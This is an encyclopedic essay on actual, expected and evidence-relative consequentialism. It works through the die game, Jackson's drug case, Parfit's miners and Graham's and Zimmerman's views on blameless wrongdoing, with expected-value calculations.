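# Actual, Expected and Evidence-Relative Consequences in Moral Evaluation

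## What does it mean to judge an act by its actual, expected or evidence-relative consequences?

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences and their value. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, which evaluates consequences by the well-being gained or lost. Consequentialists disagree about whether an act's rightness depends on the results it actually has, the results that were probable when the agent acted, or the results the agent's evidence supported. The disagreement matters mainly when a careful choice ends badly or a reckless one ends well.

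### Options, outcomes and values

An option is an act that the agent could perform at the time. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, pairs each option with the whole world that would result from it, and that world is the option's outcome. It includes well-being in any place and at any later time. Eggleston remarks that the precise moral value of acts from Plato's day is still changing as students enjoy or dislike reading the dialogues. The outcome also includes the results of other people's later choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes someone who gives a friend a set of steak knives. The pattern on the handles reminds the friend of something horrible her husband did, and she fatally stabs him. Most people, and the law, would say that she caused the death and the giver did not. Traditional consequentialists still count the death as a consequence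 of the gift, because it would not have happened if the gift had been spoons.

A value function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For classical utilitarians, the number is total pleasure minus total pain. Other consequentialists prefer a weighted sum of several goods, such as happiness, knowledge, autonomy and beauty. The dispute between actual and expected consequences arises with any value function. Consequentialism still needs some reference to value, because a theory on which acts are right if they increase the number of goats in Texas (the encyclopedia's example) is also only about consequences.

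A consequentialist ranks the outcomes of the available acts and judges each act by where its outcome ranks. In the traditional version, which Portmore sets out in *Consequentialism*, an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. If two acts tie for best, either is permissible. If two outcomes are so unlike that neither is better and they are not equally good, neither act makes the other impermissible.

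### The actual-consequence view

Read literally, that formula yields the actual-consequence view, on which an act is right if and only if no alternative would in fact have had better results. In numerical terms, A is right if and only if V(W(A)) ≥ V(W(B)) for every alternative B. An act with terrible results is therefore right if every alternative would have been worse, and an act that does a great deal of good is wrong if some alternative would have done slightly more. What the agent knew or intended does not affect whether the act is right. Philosophers also call this view objective consequentialism, or objectivism.

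Judging an act by its actual consequences means comparing it with its alternatives, which requires facts about what would have followed from the options the agent did not take. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, calls the assumption that such facts exist a startling metaphysical presupposition and considers the foundations of the view highly dubious because of it. PhilPapers' *Objective and Subjective Consequentialism* makes the related point that each act has exactly one possible outcome if determinism is true. If determinism is false, there may be no fact about what an untaken option would have led to, only possible outcomes with a probability for each. A defender of actual consequences who accepts this has to use those probabilities in place of actual results, at least for the options nobody took.

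### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability given the act:

EV(A) = Σ P(o | A) × V(o)

In a case from PhilPapers, someone has shaken a die in a cup and turned the cup over on the table. The die shows a six, but the player cannot see it. The player can pay $6 to have the cup lifted, and receives $12 if the die shows a six and nothing otherwise. Paying therefore brings either a net gain of $6 or a net loss of $6. If each dollar counts as one unit of value, the expected value of paying is (1/6 × 6) + (5/6 × −6) = −4, and the value of declining is 0. A player who maximises expected value therefore declines, whereas on the actual-consequence view the right act is to pay, because the die does show a six.

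The expected value is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so despite its name it need not be a result that anyone expects. In this game it is a loss of $4, which is not one of the possible outcomes. It also changes with the probabilities. Paying breaks even when the probability of a six is one half, so a player who had glimpsed enough of the die for a six to be more likely than not, given what they saw, ought to pay.

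"Expected" leaves open which probabilities to use, so the same game supports at least three calculations. The die has already landed, so the objective chance that it shows a six, meaning the probability fixed by the physical facts, is 1. The player's evidence supports a probability of 1/6. A player with an unfounded hunch may be nine-tenths sure that it shows a six.

| Source of the probability | Probability of a six | Expected value of paying | Better option |
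|---|---|---|---|
| Objective chance | 1 | +$6 | Pay |
| The player's evidence | 1/6 | −$4 | Decline |
| The player's hunch | 9/10 | +$4.80 | Pay |

Judging an act by objective chances gives the same answer as judging it by actual results once the outcome is fixed. The two differ only when the outcome is not yet fixed, as with a future roll, if the roll is genuinely random. On the evidence-relative view, shown in the second row, what is right depends on what the agent's evidence supports. On the belief-relative view, it depends on what the agent actually believes, whether or not the evidence supports it, so the player with the hunch ought to pay.

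Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, uses "prospectivism" for evidence-relative views and "subjectivism" for belief-relative ones. She also shows that the boundary between them is blurred, because a theorist can mix elements of both. The picture of the situation, the probabilities and the values can each be the agent's own or those a reasonable person would have in the same position. Frank Jackson, an influential defender of expected value, appears on Mason's reading to combine the agent's actual beliefs with reasonable probability estimates and the true account of value.

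Judging an act by the evidence also does not commit anyone to the formula above. Evidence-relativity concerns where the probabilities come from, while expected value is one way of combining them with values. Mason allows that where risks fall heavily on one person or group, the more fitting response to uncertainty may be maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Most writers accept both evidence-relativity and expected value, and it is easy to forget that the two are separate.

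### Foreseen, foreseeable, intended and likely

Everyday moral talk has other ways to discount bad luck, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two sets of cases in which they differ. In one, Alice finds a runaway teenager who wants money to get home. She reasonably believes that a bus ticket will help, so she buys one and puts the teenager on the bus, but a freak accident kills the teenager. Judged by its actual results, buying the ticket was wrong.

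The other cases concern rotten meat. Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing the rot on it, which he could easily have seen had he paid attention. His wife Carol does notice, but she does not want to buy more meat, so she serves it and hopes for the best. Their son Don, too young to know that rotten meat makes people ill, gives some to his little sister. In each case the children who eat it fall sick. Whether each person acted wrongly depends on which consequences count:

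| Consequences that count | Alice | Bob | Carol | Don |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Objectively likely | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Foreseeable by the agent | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Foreseen by the agent | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Intended by the agent | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |

Every row has a different pattern. Don's case is a problem for anyone who wants a single notion of "probable consequences", because sickness was likely given the state of the meat but not at all likely given his evidence. Bob's case is a problem for the evidence-relative view in particular, because the rot was in plain sight but he failed to look at it, and it is debatable whether his evidence includes it.

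Carol's case shows why expected value is a more precise standard than foresight. She foresees a risk that the children will get sick and hopes they won't. A test of foreseen consequences has to count the sickness as either foreseen or not, but an expected-value calculation gives it a weight and compares the total with the alternative, the small expense of buying fresh meat. The comparison favors the fresh meat even if she thinks the children will probably be fine. Her intentions are innocent enough, which is a good reason for consequentialists not to use intentions as their standard.

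### Criterion and decision procedure

Critics of utilitarianism have long objected that nobody can work out all the effects of every option on everyone for all time. The standard reply distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which states what makes acts right whether or not anyone can apply it, from a decision procedure, which is a series of steps an agent can follow to reach a choice. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that objections based on how hard the theory is to apply in practice fail because they do not distinguish the two sharply enough.

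The classical utilitarians had said much the same. Bentham did not expect people to work strictly through his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgement. Mill thought it a mistake to believe that utilitarians want people to fix their minds on the world or society at large. Sidgwick wrote that the end that supplies the criterion of rightness need not always be the one we consciously aim at.

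The actual-consequence view can be true even if nobody applies it. The encyclopedia compares it to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball even though golfers don't calculate it before a shot. The view can even favor not applying it, since people who try to calculate consequences may make serious mistakes and get better results by following ordinary moral rules. Similarly, a good investment is one with a high total return, but many investors do best to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it.

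Philosophers have proposed expected value in both roles. Fred Feldman, who is sceptical of both proposals, distinguishes utilitarians who replace actual with expected utility in the principle itself from those who keep the original principle and add a decision procedure that uses expected utility. In the game with the die, both groups would advise the player to decline. Once the cup comes off, the first group would say that the player who declined acted rightly, while the second would say that the player followed the proper procedure but did the wrong thing.

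Philosophers disagree about how much the separation achieves. Its defenders reply that a criterion is still indirectly useful, for choosing among decision procedures and improving them with experience. That seems right, but a person choosing a procedure doesn't know the actual results of adopting it either, and has to rely on evidence about how such procedures tend to turn out. Jackson wanted more than indirect usefulness. In a passage that Mason quotes, he holds that a guide to action must in some sense be "present to the agent's mind", and that any proper ethical theory must include an account from the agent's own perspective. On this view, a criterion that nobody can apply is incomplete, even if it is true.

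### Two meanings of "subjective consequentialism"

The same distinction clears up the confusing label "subjective consequentialism". Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, defined it as the view that whenever people face a choice, they should try to determine which available act would most promote the good and then try to act accordingly. It prescribes a way of deliberating. Objective consequentialism, in his usage, is the criterion that an act is right if, of those available, it would in fact most promote the good.

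Railton describes Juan, a devoted husband who does things for his wife because he loves her. When asked about needier people he could help instead, Juan answers that the world is better with relationships like theirs in it, and that nobody could have such a relationship while always asking who has the most need. He would change his life if he came to think it morally indefensible, but he does not calculate the consequences of each kindness. Railton calls such a person a sophisticated consequentialist, someone who is committed to acting for the best but not to any particular method of doing so. Some emergencies leave no time to deliberate, and some choices, such as which shoelace to tie first, are too trivial to deliberate about. Always deliberating would also lead to a regress, because one would first have to decide how long to deliberate, and before that how long to spend on that decision.

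In Portmore's work and on PhilPapers, "subjective consequentialism" instead means the view that acts should be judged by their expected value or by the agent's evidence about outcomes. This is also a criterion for judging acts, and it implies nothing about how an agent should deliberate. A swimmer who saves a drowning child without a moment's thought may well do the act with the highest expected value, while someone who calculates diligently may fail to do so because of an arithmetic mistake. Railton remarks in a footnote that his main arguments could be restated with expected value in place of actual outcomes, since the course with the highest expected value need not be the one that a calculating agent would take. His examples therefore count against constant calculation but don't settle whether acts should be judged by actual or expected value.

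### How the debate developed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists reliance on actual consequences among the claims that the classical utilitarians, including Sidgwick, accepted. But it was G. E. Moore, in *Ethics* (1912), who raised the choice between actual and expected value, and he favoured actual value. Two years later, Broad (1914) compared Moore with Bertrand Russell, whose account of rightness included probable consequences, and called Moore's theory simpler and "at first sight, much more paradoxical". J. J. C. Smart, the leading utilitarian of the following generation, is hard to place. Mason lists him among the prospectivists, yet Mason (2014), in *The Cambridge Companion to Utilitarianism*, points out that Smart called right whatever would actually have the best consequences, while also holding that one ought to maximise probable benefit, and that he never defended the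 divergence. Opinion shifted with Jackson's 1991 paper about a doctor who must choose between a safe but imperfect drug and two others, one of which would cure the patient and the other kill. According to *A consequentialist distinction between what we ought to do* (2008), many philosophers have taken that example to be decisive against Moore, though Feldman, Julia Driver and Peter Graham are among those who have continued to defend actual consequences.

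## Can an act be right when the agent knows it is not the best one?

A careful person normally tries to do what is best and sometimes fails. Moore and others who judge acts by their actual consequences can describe such a failure as an honest attempt at the right act. The doctor in Frank Jackson's example is harder for them to describe, because she makes no such attempt. She prescribes one drug knowing that another would be better for her patient, and almost everyone thinks she chooses sensibly. Philosophers now call choices like hers Jackson cases.

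### The drug case

In Jackson's (1991) *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, the patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint and drug A is the safe choice. Later writers changed the letters and some details. The version below, with B as the safe drug, comes from Feldman's (2006) *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*. Dr. Jill is treating John for a nasty disease. Drug B is sure to cure him but has uncomfortable side effects. One of drugs A and C would cure him without side effects and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Feldman picked the values arbitrarily.

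| Treatment | Possible results | Probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete cure (+100) or death (−100) | 1/2 each | 0 |
| B | Cure with side effects (+75) | 1 | +75 |
| C | Complete cure (+100) or death (−100) | 1/2 each | 0 |
| None | John stays ill (−50) | 1 | −50 |

The expected value of A is (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0, and C has the same expected value. B has only one possible result, so its expected value is the value of that result.

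Better evidence could change which drug Jill should prescribe. If p is the probability that A is the cure, the expected value of A is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, which exceeds B's 75 only when p is above 0.875. Since C is the cure whenever A isn't, C has a higher expected value than B only when p is below 0.125. Jill should therefore prescribe B whenever p is between 0.125 and 0.875. If a test left her 80 per cent confident that A is the cure, she should still prescribe B, because the expected value of A would be 60.

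The case doesn't depend on Feldman's numbers. Michael Zimmerman assigns 50 to a complete cure, 40 to a partial cure, 0 to permanent illness and −100 to death. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith 2011) sets out these values in a table. On them, A and C each have an expected value of −25 and B has 40. Jill would need to be more than 93 per cent sure that A would bring a complete cure before preferring it to B.

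The example also doesn't show that agents should always play safe. In *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, Zimmerman (2007) describes a doctor driving to a patient who needs help. Route A takes 30 minutes. One of routes B and C takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours because of roadworks, but the doctor doesn't know which. She ought to take route A unless arriving five minutes sooner would save the patient's life, in which case she ought to gamble on B or C. Similarly, in Feldman's version, the safe option, B, beats an even gamble only because its value is above 0.

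### Two rules that fail

The drug case counts against two rules that Jill might try to follow. One is to do what is in fact best. Jill can't use this rule to choose between A and C, because she can't tell which of them is best, but she can use it to eliminate B, which she knows is not. The rule is therefore worse than useless to her, since it excludes the only sensible treatment and leaves her to guess which of the other two drugs would cure John and which would kill him.

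A natural repair is to do what is most likely to be best, which works for many ordinary decisions under uncertainty but fails here for much the same reason. A and C each have a probability of one half of being the best treatment, and B is certain not to be. If the odds shifted to 60 per cent in favour of A, the rule would require Jill to prescribe A, even though it would have a 40 per cent chance of killing John and an expected value of only 20. The rule considers only how likely each option is to be best and ignores how much worse the other options are.

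Zimmerman first states his evidence-relative theory, the Prospective View, as a requirement to do what is probably best, but he drops that wording because of Jackson's case. He instead requires the option with the best prospect, meaning the one that is most reasonable given the risks. The two requirements pick out the same option when success is all or nothing. If someone has promised to return a book by Friday and only its arrival matters, the best prospect is the delivery service most likely to get it there on time. The requirements differ when the book's condition matters too. Suppose one service will deliver it in pretty good condition. Of two others, one will deliver it in slightly better condition and the other will mangle it, but the sender can't tell which is which. The sender should use the first service, even though one of the others would certainly do better.

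### The miners

Donald Regan described a choice of this kind before Jackson did, in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), and Derek Parfit made a version about miners famous. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, A or B, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten survive, but if they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only one miner drowns. The rescuers' evidence does not favour either shaft.

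Blocking either shaft saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. Blocking a shaft would have the higher expected value only if the rescuers were more than 90 per cent sure that the miners were in it. Unlike the values in the drug case, these numbers are not arbitrary, provided that every life counts equally and nothing else is at stake. The sensible choice also has a worse outcome than in the drug case. Jill's safe drug gives John some side effects, whereas the rescuers knowingly allow a death that they could have prevented by blocking the right shaft. Most people still think the rescuers should block neither.

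Defenders of actual consequences can also draw an argument from the miners case. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Each step seems right, but the conclusion conflicts with the verdict that they ought to block neither. A defender of actual consequences can accept the conclusion, while everyone else has to explain where the argument goes wrong. One explanation is that people hear "if the miners are in A" as "if the rescuers learn that the miners are in A". A newer miners puzzle bears on whether "ought" has more than one sense.

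### From the case to the conclusion

Jackson concluded that judging acts by their actual consequences gives the wrong account of what people ought to do. He did not set the argument out in steps, but Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, offers a reconstruction. With the letters changed to match Feldman's version, it runs:

1. Jill should prescribe B.
2. If Jill should prescribe B, she has a moral obligation to prescribe it.
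3. So Jill has a moral obligation to prescribe B.
4. If the actual-consequence view is true, she has no such obligation.
5. So the actual-consequence view is false.

Premise 4 follows from the description of the case, and hardly anyone disputes premise 1. The argument therefore depends on premise 2, which Spelman himself rejects. People should perhaps give more to charity than they are obliged to, and they should keep their elbows off the table for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Peter Graham, who defends actual consequences, uses a similar gap between what people should do and what they are morally obliged to do to resist the argument. On Spelman's account, Graham grants that Jill should prescribe B but takes this "should" to be pragmatic, so it implies nothing about her moral obligations. Spelman finds this implausible, and he seems right, since Jill's reason for avoiding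 A and C is that one of them would kill her patient.

Judgments made in hindsight raise another problem for premise 2. Suppose that after Jill prescribes B, a better-informed colleague tells her that A was the perfect cure. She might well say, "I should have prescribed A." If every "should" of this kind implied an obligation, she would have been obliged to prescribe A and also obliged to prescribe B.

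Spelman asks whether Jill would admit to having violated a moral obligation, instead of asking what she should have done. He thinks she obviously would not, and he concludes that she had no obligation to prescribe A. His question avoids the ambiguity of "should". But to say that someone violated an obligation is usually to accuse them of something, so Jill may refuse to say it only because she is not to blame. Some defenders of actual consequences hold that she is blameless even though prescribing B was wrong.

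### Is guidance a fair demand?

Jackson's deeper reason for connecting what Jill should do with what is right was his demand that an ethical theory give agents a guide present to their own minds. The fact that A would cure John is not present to Jill's mind, so it can't guide her. If Jackson is right, the comparison between a criterion of rightness and the laws of physics fails, because a golf ball moves according to those laws without making any decisions, while Jill has to decide what to do.

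The obvious reply is that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove, because anyone who separates the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure denies that the criterion has to be usable. Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, argues that every argument of this type faces a dilemma. If it requires a lot of guidance, the actual-consequence view clearly fails the requirement, but the view's defenders have no reason to accept the requirement. If it requires only a little, they can accept the requirement, but it is harder to show that their view fails it.

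Fox chooses the modest requirement. His first premise is that a normative theory can sometimes guide action correctly. This happens when someone does what the theory requires because they correctly recognise that the theory requires it. His second premise is that this could never happen if what people ought to do depended on all the facts, including those they cannot access. It follows that what people ought to do does not depend on all the facts.

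The second premise is surprising. If a laboratory report told Jill that A was the cure, she could apparently prescribe A because it would have the best results. To reach his conclusion, Fox assumes that if all the facts determine what people ought to do, they also determine what people ought to believe. He defends this assumption with the case of a doctor who has strong but misleading evidence that a lethal pill is a cure. If her evidence determines what she ought to believe but the facts determine what she ought to do, then she ought to believe that she ought to prescribe the pill, and she also ought not to intend to prescribe it. Fox points out that philosophers widely regard believing that one ought to do something without intending to do it as irrational. A defender of actual consequences who accepts this mismatch can reject his assumption, in which case the argument fails.

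Even if Fox's argument succeeds, it does not establish the stronger demand that Jackson's case suggests. Fox's first premise could be true even if no theory can guide people who, like Jill, choose in ignorance. Jill would be entitled to guidance only on a stronger premise, such as that a true theory must be usable by anyone who has to choose. That premise is too strong, because it would also count against evidence-relative views, since some people lack the time, information or skill to work out what their evidence supports.

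Zimmerman's argument for the Prospective View does not depend on whether the view can guide people. He holds that people ought to take the option with the best prospect even when they don't know which one it is. According to Smith, he admits that this is unhelpful, but says he gave up actual consequences because they give the wrong verdict about Jill, not because he was looking for helpful advice. Smith doubts that getting the verdict right can be separated from giving helpful advice. If Jill knew everything, she would have no use for the Prospective View, and Smith thinks the view is plausible only because people can use it when they can't identify the best act.

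### Would a conscientious person knowingly do wrong?

Zimmerman used to believe that ignorance affects only how people should be judged for what they do, not what they ought to do. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), he credits Jackson's example with changing his mind. He admits that he had known the example for several years before he saw its force, and that he had also read Regan's earlier case without seeing its importance.

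He had reason to think that simpler examples would not persuade a defender of actual consequences. W. D. Ross imagined a driver about to turn from a side road onto a main road, and held that the driver has an obligation to slow down whether or not any traffic is coming. Moore's answer to cases like this was that a driver who fails to slow down may deserve blame without having done anything wrong, if the road turns out to be clear. Zimmerman regards this as a powerful answer, but he thinks that Jackson's case defeats it. His argument can be put in four steps:

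1. A morally conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall.
2. A conscientious person in Jill's position would prescribe B, even if she accepted the actual-consequence view.
3. If the actual-consequence view were true, prescribing B would be wrong, and a conscientious person who accepted the view would know it.
4. So the actual-consequence view is false.

In support of the first premise, Zimmerman says that when conscientious people ask what they ought to do, they are asking about their overall moral obligation. He supports the second partly by pointing to friends who insist that Jill ought to give John whichever of A and C would cure him. Zimmerman is sure that they would prescribe B without hesitation in her place, and he infers that they don't really believe what they say.

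That inference is too quick, because his friends may sincerely believe that prescribing B is wrong and be prepared to do it anyway. If so, and if they are as conscientious as he thinks, they are counterexamples to his first premise. A review of Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, suggests how a defender of actual consequences could explain their behaviour. Conscientious people normally avoid acts they know to be wrong because they can normally identify a permissible act, but Jill can't. Prescribing A might be permissible, but it might also kill John, and fear of that much worse wrong could lead a conscientious doctor to prescribe B. If the first premise applies only where the agent can identify a permissible act, it doesn't apply to Jill. A drawback of this explanation is that Jill's question about what she ought to do has a true answer that she would be reckless to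 try to follow.

One of Smith's two further objections to the premise concerns how sure Jill is that she is doing wrong. Suppose she has good evidence for the actual-consequence view, so that the probability that prescribing B is wrong is 0.9998. Zimmerman accepts that a conscientious person may risk doing wrong, and Smith thinks that Jill would still be wisest to prescribe B. The same holds at 0.99998, and at any higher probability short of certainty. John's prospects are the same in all these cases. Yet if Jill becomes convinced that the view is true, Zimmerman's premise implies that she can no longer prescribe B and remain conscientious. Smith finds no reason to draw a line there.

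In her other objection, Smith uses Zimmerman's reasoning against his own view. Harry is a doctor whose patient, Renee, has a moderately serious tremor. He can leave it untreated or prescribe one of two treatments, F and G. If he does nothing, the worst that can happen is that the tremor continues and Renee loses the use of her right foot, a total value of −30. With F she could lose the use of her left hand, for a total of −110, and with G the use of her right hand, for −160. Harry can't estimate any of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him, however, that doing nothing does not maximise expected value. (Smith supplies figures that the colleague might have in mind, on which doing nothing comes to −24 and treatment F to 7.)

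Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would do nothing, because either treatment could do such severe harm. Harry would then be choosing an option he knows is wrong on the Prospective View. By Zimmerman's reasoning, that view must be false too, and the correct one would be maximin, which favours doing nothing because its worst outcome, −30, is the least bad of the three. Smith calls this a wild conclusion and takes it to show that the argument can't establish any theory of obligation. But Harry's case is less clear than Jill's, because the colleague's assurance is good evidence for treating Renee, and Zimmerman could say that a conscientious doctor would act on it.

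Bykvist (2018), in *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, argues that a conscientious agent who is uncertain about fundamental moral questions can rationally choose an option that is certain to be wrong. For illustration, suppose a scientist is equally divided between two moral theories. On one, her planned experiment is gravely wrong because of what it does to the animals, and cancelling it is right. On the other, cancelling is gravely wrong because patients need the results, and the full experiment is right. A reduced experiment would be slightly wrong on both. Like Jill, she has a safe option that she knows is not the best one, but more facts about the animals or the patients would not help her identify a better one. It seems that a conscientious person would choose the reduced experiment, although she would be certain that it was wrong.

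Zimmerman has a partial answer, because his theory accounts for uncertainty about values as well as results. He replaces expected value with what he calls expectable value, which also depends on the agent's evidence about how good or bad each result would be. On that measure, the reduced experiment may be right. But a conscientious scientist who is unsure whether Zimmerman's theory is true, or who rejects it, would still have good reason to choose the reduced experiment while believing it to be wrong.

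## Can a defender of actual consequences say the act is wrong but not blameworthy?

Defenders of actual consequences agree that Jill deserves no blame for prescribing B, the safe drug, and that she would deserve a great deal for gambling with John's life by prescribing A or C. But they hold that prescribing B is wrong, because one of the other drugs would have cured him without side effects. This would make her choice an example of blameless wrongdoing. If it is, the intuition that she chooses well may be about blame, and it doesn't refute the actual-consequence view.

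### Moore on rightness and blame

In 1912, Moore considered a man who takes every possible care to choose the best action, but whose choice turns out worse than an alternative because of an unforeseeable accident. Moore thought that the man acted wrongly and might even deserve praise. It seems outrageous to say that he acted wrongly, but Moore replied that people would naturally say the man is not to blame, which leaves open whether he acted rightly.

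On Moore's account, saying that an act deserves blame means that it would be right to blame the agent for it. This is a judgment about a second act, the blaming, which has its own consequences. Blaming the careful man would do no good and probably some harm, so it would be wrong. Blaming a careless man might make him more careful in future, so it could be right even if his carelessness turned out well. Broad noticed early on that Moore's theory makes much use of justifiable praise and blame.

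If Moore's standard of rightness also applies to blaming, this account has the awkward result that people can deserve unfair blame. Suppose a newspaper's unfair attack on Jill shames her hospital into buying a test that identifies the right drug and saves many later patients. If no alternative would have done as much good, the account implies that the attack was right and that Jill deserved it. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Peter Graham (2021) avoids this problem by using a conception of blameworthiness that goes back to P. F. Strawson, on which people are blameworthy for an act if and only if guilt, resentment or indignation would be an appropriate response to it. Indignation at Jill would be inappropriate however useful it turned out to be.

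Moore also considered the agent's choice before the consequences are known. If all the evidence favours one course of action, everyone would say that the agent ought to take it. Moore thought this would be a reasonable thing to say, because people can reasonably assert what is very probable, but that it might still be false. An agent who ignores the evidence and happens to do what is best would then deserve the strongest condemnation for a right act. Moore accepted this conclusion, though he admitted that it is paradoxical.

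Moore's treatment of advance judgments doesn't extend to the drug case, because it relies on the probability that the recommended course is the best one, and drug B is certain not to be the best. Anyone who accepts Moore's view and tells Jill that she ought to prescribe B is saying something they know to be false, so a defender of actual consequences has to explain in some other way why this is good advice.

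### A lesser wrong to avoid the risk of a greater one

Graham has defended objectivism since 2010. His 2021 book gives a qualified defence, arguing that none of the arguments against the view is conclusive. In one case, Gomez is looking for her wallet in the dark, and Chen can help by flipping a light switch. All of Chen's evidence suggests that this will only turn on the light, but it will in fact set off a bomb and kill twenty innocent people. Graham says that for an objectivist, flipping the switch is wrong, but Chen is blameless if she does it. She would even be blameworthy for not flipping it, since as far as she knows she would be refusing to help when helping would harm or inconvenience no one.

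Graham gives a more ordinary example of an act that is wrong but not blameworthy, which suggests that the distinction is not just a device for rescuing a theory. Someone leaves a cloakroom with another person's jacket, which is identical to his own. He violates the owner's rights, but if he could not have known that the jacket wasn't his, indignation at him would be out of place.

Unlike Chen and the man with the jacket, Jill knows that she is doing wrong. Zimmerman's argument against the actual-consequence view relied on this difference, since its first premise was that a morally conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. Graham agrees that conscientious people care about avoiding wrongdoing, but he thinks they care more about avoiding grave wrongs than minor ones. *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness*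 defends the same view. Richard Chappell explains in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) that, for Graham, a conscientious person will choose a safe but slightly wrong option to avoid risking a much graver wrong.

Applied to the drug case, the defence goes as follows. Suppose that A is the cure, although Jill doesn't know it.

1. Prescribing A would be right, and prescribing B or C would be wrong.
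2. The two wrongs are not equally grave. Prescribing B would give John side effects that he could have avoided, while prescribing C would kill him.
3. Jill knows that prescribing B is wrong, but also that it is only slightly wrong. As far as she can tell, prescribing A is as likely to kill John as to be right, and so is prescribing C.
4. A conscientious person in her position would be much more troubled by an even chance of killing John than by the certainty of giving him side effects.
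5. She would therefore prescribe B while believing it to be wrong. Her choice would express the right concern for John, so nobody could appropriately resent it.

A consequentialist can measure how grave a wrong is by how far the act's value falls short of the best available. On Feldman's values, where a complete cure is worth 100, B falls short by 25 whichever drug is the cure. A falls short by 0 if it is the cure and by 200 if it isn't, so its expected shortfall is the average, 100, and the same is true of C. Leaving John untreated falls short by 150. B therefore has the smallest expected shortfall.

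B also has the highest expected value, and this is no coincidence. If M is the value of the best available act, the expected shortfall of any act X is

E[M − V(X)] = E[M] − EV(X)

As long as Jill's choice doesn't affect which drug is the cure, E[M] is the same for every option, so the act with the smallest expected shortfall is the act with the highest expected value. On this measure, a conscientious believer in actual consequences would make the same choices as someone who thinks expected value determines what is right. She would be more cautious if she thought the gravity of a wrong grows faster than the loss of value. On the measure above, killing John is eight times as grave as giving him avoidable side effects, so she would have to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that A was the cure before preferring it to B. If she thought killing him was sixteen times as grave, she would have to be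 more than 93.75 per cent sure.

### What is Jill's excuse?

Ignorance usually excuses people by keeping them from realising that they are acting wrongly. Chen has this excuse, but Jill can't. A defender of actual consequences can say that ignorance excuses Jill in another way, by keeping her from knowing which alternative is right. She could have avoided wrongdoing only by guessing, and a bad guess would have killed John.

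This fits the usual account of excuses. In *Blameworthiness Implies 'Ought not'*, Chevarie-Cossette (2024) says that to offer an excuse is to explain that one did the wrong thing without ill will or without full control of one's behaviour. Jill has full control, but her choice shows concern for John and no ill will.

It is still an odd excuse, because an excuse normally makes a wrong act forgivable, whereas B is the only drug Jill could prescribe without deserving blame. Chevarie-Cossette also points out that people don't particularly like having excuses, and that there is something derogatory about needing one. Jill would probably be puzzled if a colleague offered to excuse her for prescribing B. The defender can reply that people seldom have to judge an act separately from the agent. That may explain her puzzlement, but the defender still has to say that an exemplary doctor needs an excuse.

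### Can the theory guide her?

Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, objects that the appeal to blame doesn't explain how Jill could be guided to the only reasonable choice. Moore assumed that people could be guided by their justified beliefs about what they ought to do, even when those beliefs were false. But if Jill accepts Moore's view, she has a justified belief that she ought not to prescribe B. Like Fox, Kiesewetter relies on the link between believing that one ought to do something and intending to do it. He concludes that a rational doctor who accepted Moore's view would have to rule out B and gamble on one of the other drugs.

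Graham answers complaints of this kind by comparing morality with self-interest. Suppose someone who cares only about her own well-being comes to accept hedonism, the view that well-being depends on the pleasures and pains in a person's life. Hedonism is about actual pleasures and pains, not evidence about them. She can still use it when she is uncertain, by working out how well off she would be in each possible outcome and applying a reasonable decision theory to the results. A conscientious person can use an objective moral theory in the same way. A critic might object that the moral theory then guides her only with the help of a decision theory. Graham replies that people can't apply any moral theory without deductive logic, and asks why logic should be allowed but not decision theory.

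Decision theory differs from logic in that it can lead someone from a true moral theory and true information to an act that is wrong according to the theory, as it does in Jill's case. Logic can't do this because it only draws out what the theory already implies. Hedonism doesn't conflict with decision theory in this way, since it is about what is good for people and not about what they ought to do. For the comparison to work, an objective moral theory has to rank possible wrongs by how grave they are, as well as classify acts as right or wrong, so that the decision theory has something to weigh. Graham's degrees of wrongness provide this ranking.

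Kiesewetter's argument also assumes that if Jill believes prescribing B is morally wrong, she must conclude that she ought not to do it. Graham thinks that what people should do can differ from what they are morally obliged to do. If he is right, that step fails, and Jill can rationally intend to prescribe B. But moral wrongness would then no longer settle what a conscientious person should do, even though Graham holds that wrongness is what such a person is ultimately concerned about when she deliberates. He can reply that she is concerned about how much wrong she might do, and that her decision depends on the risks.

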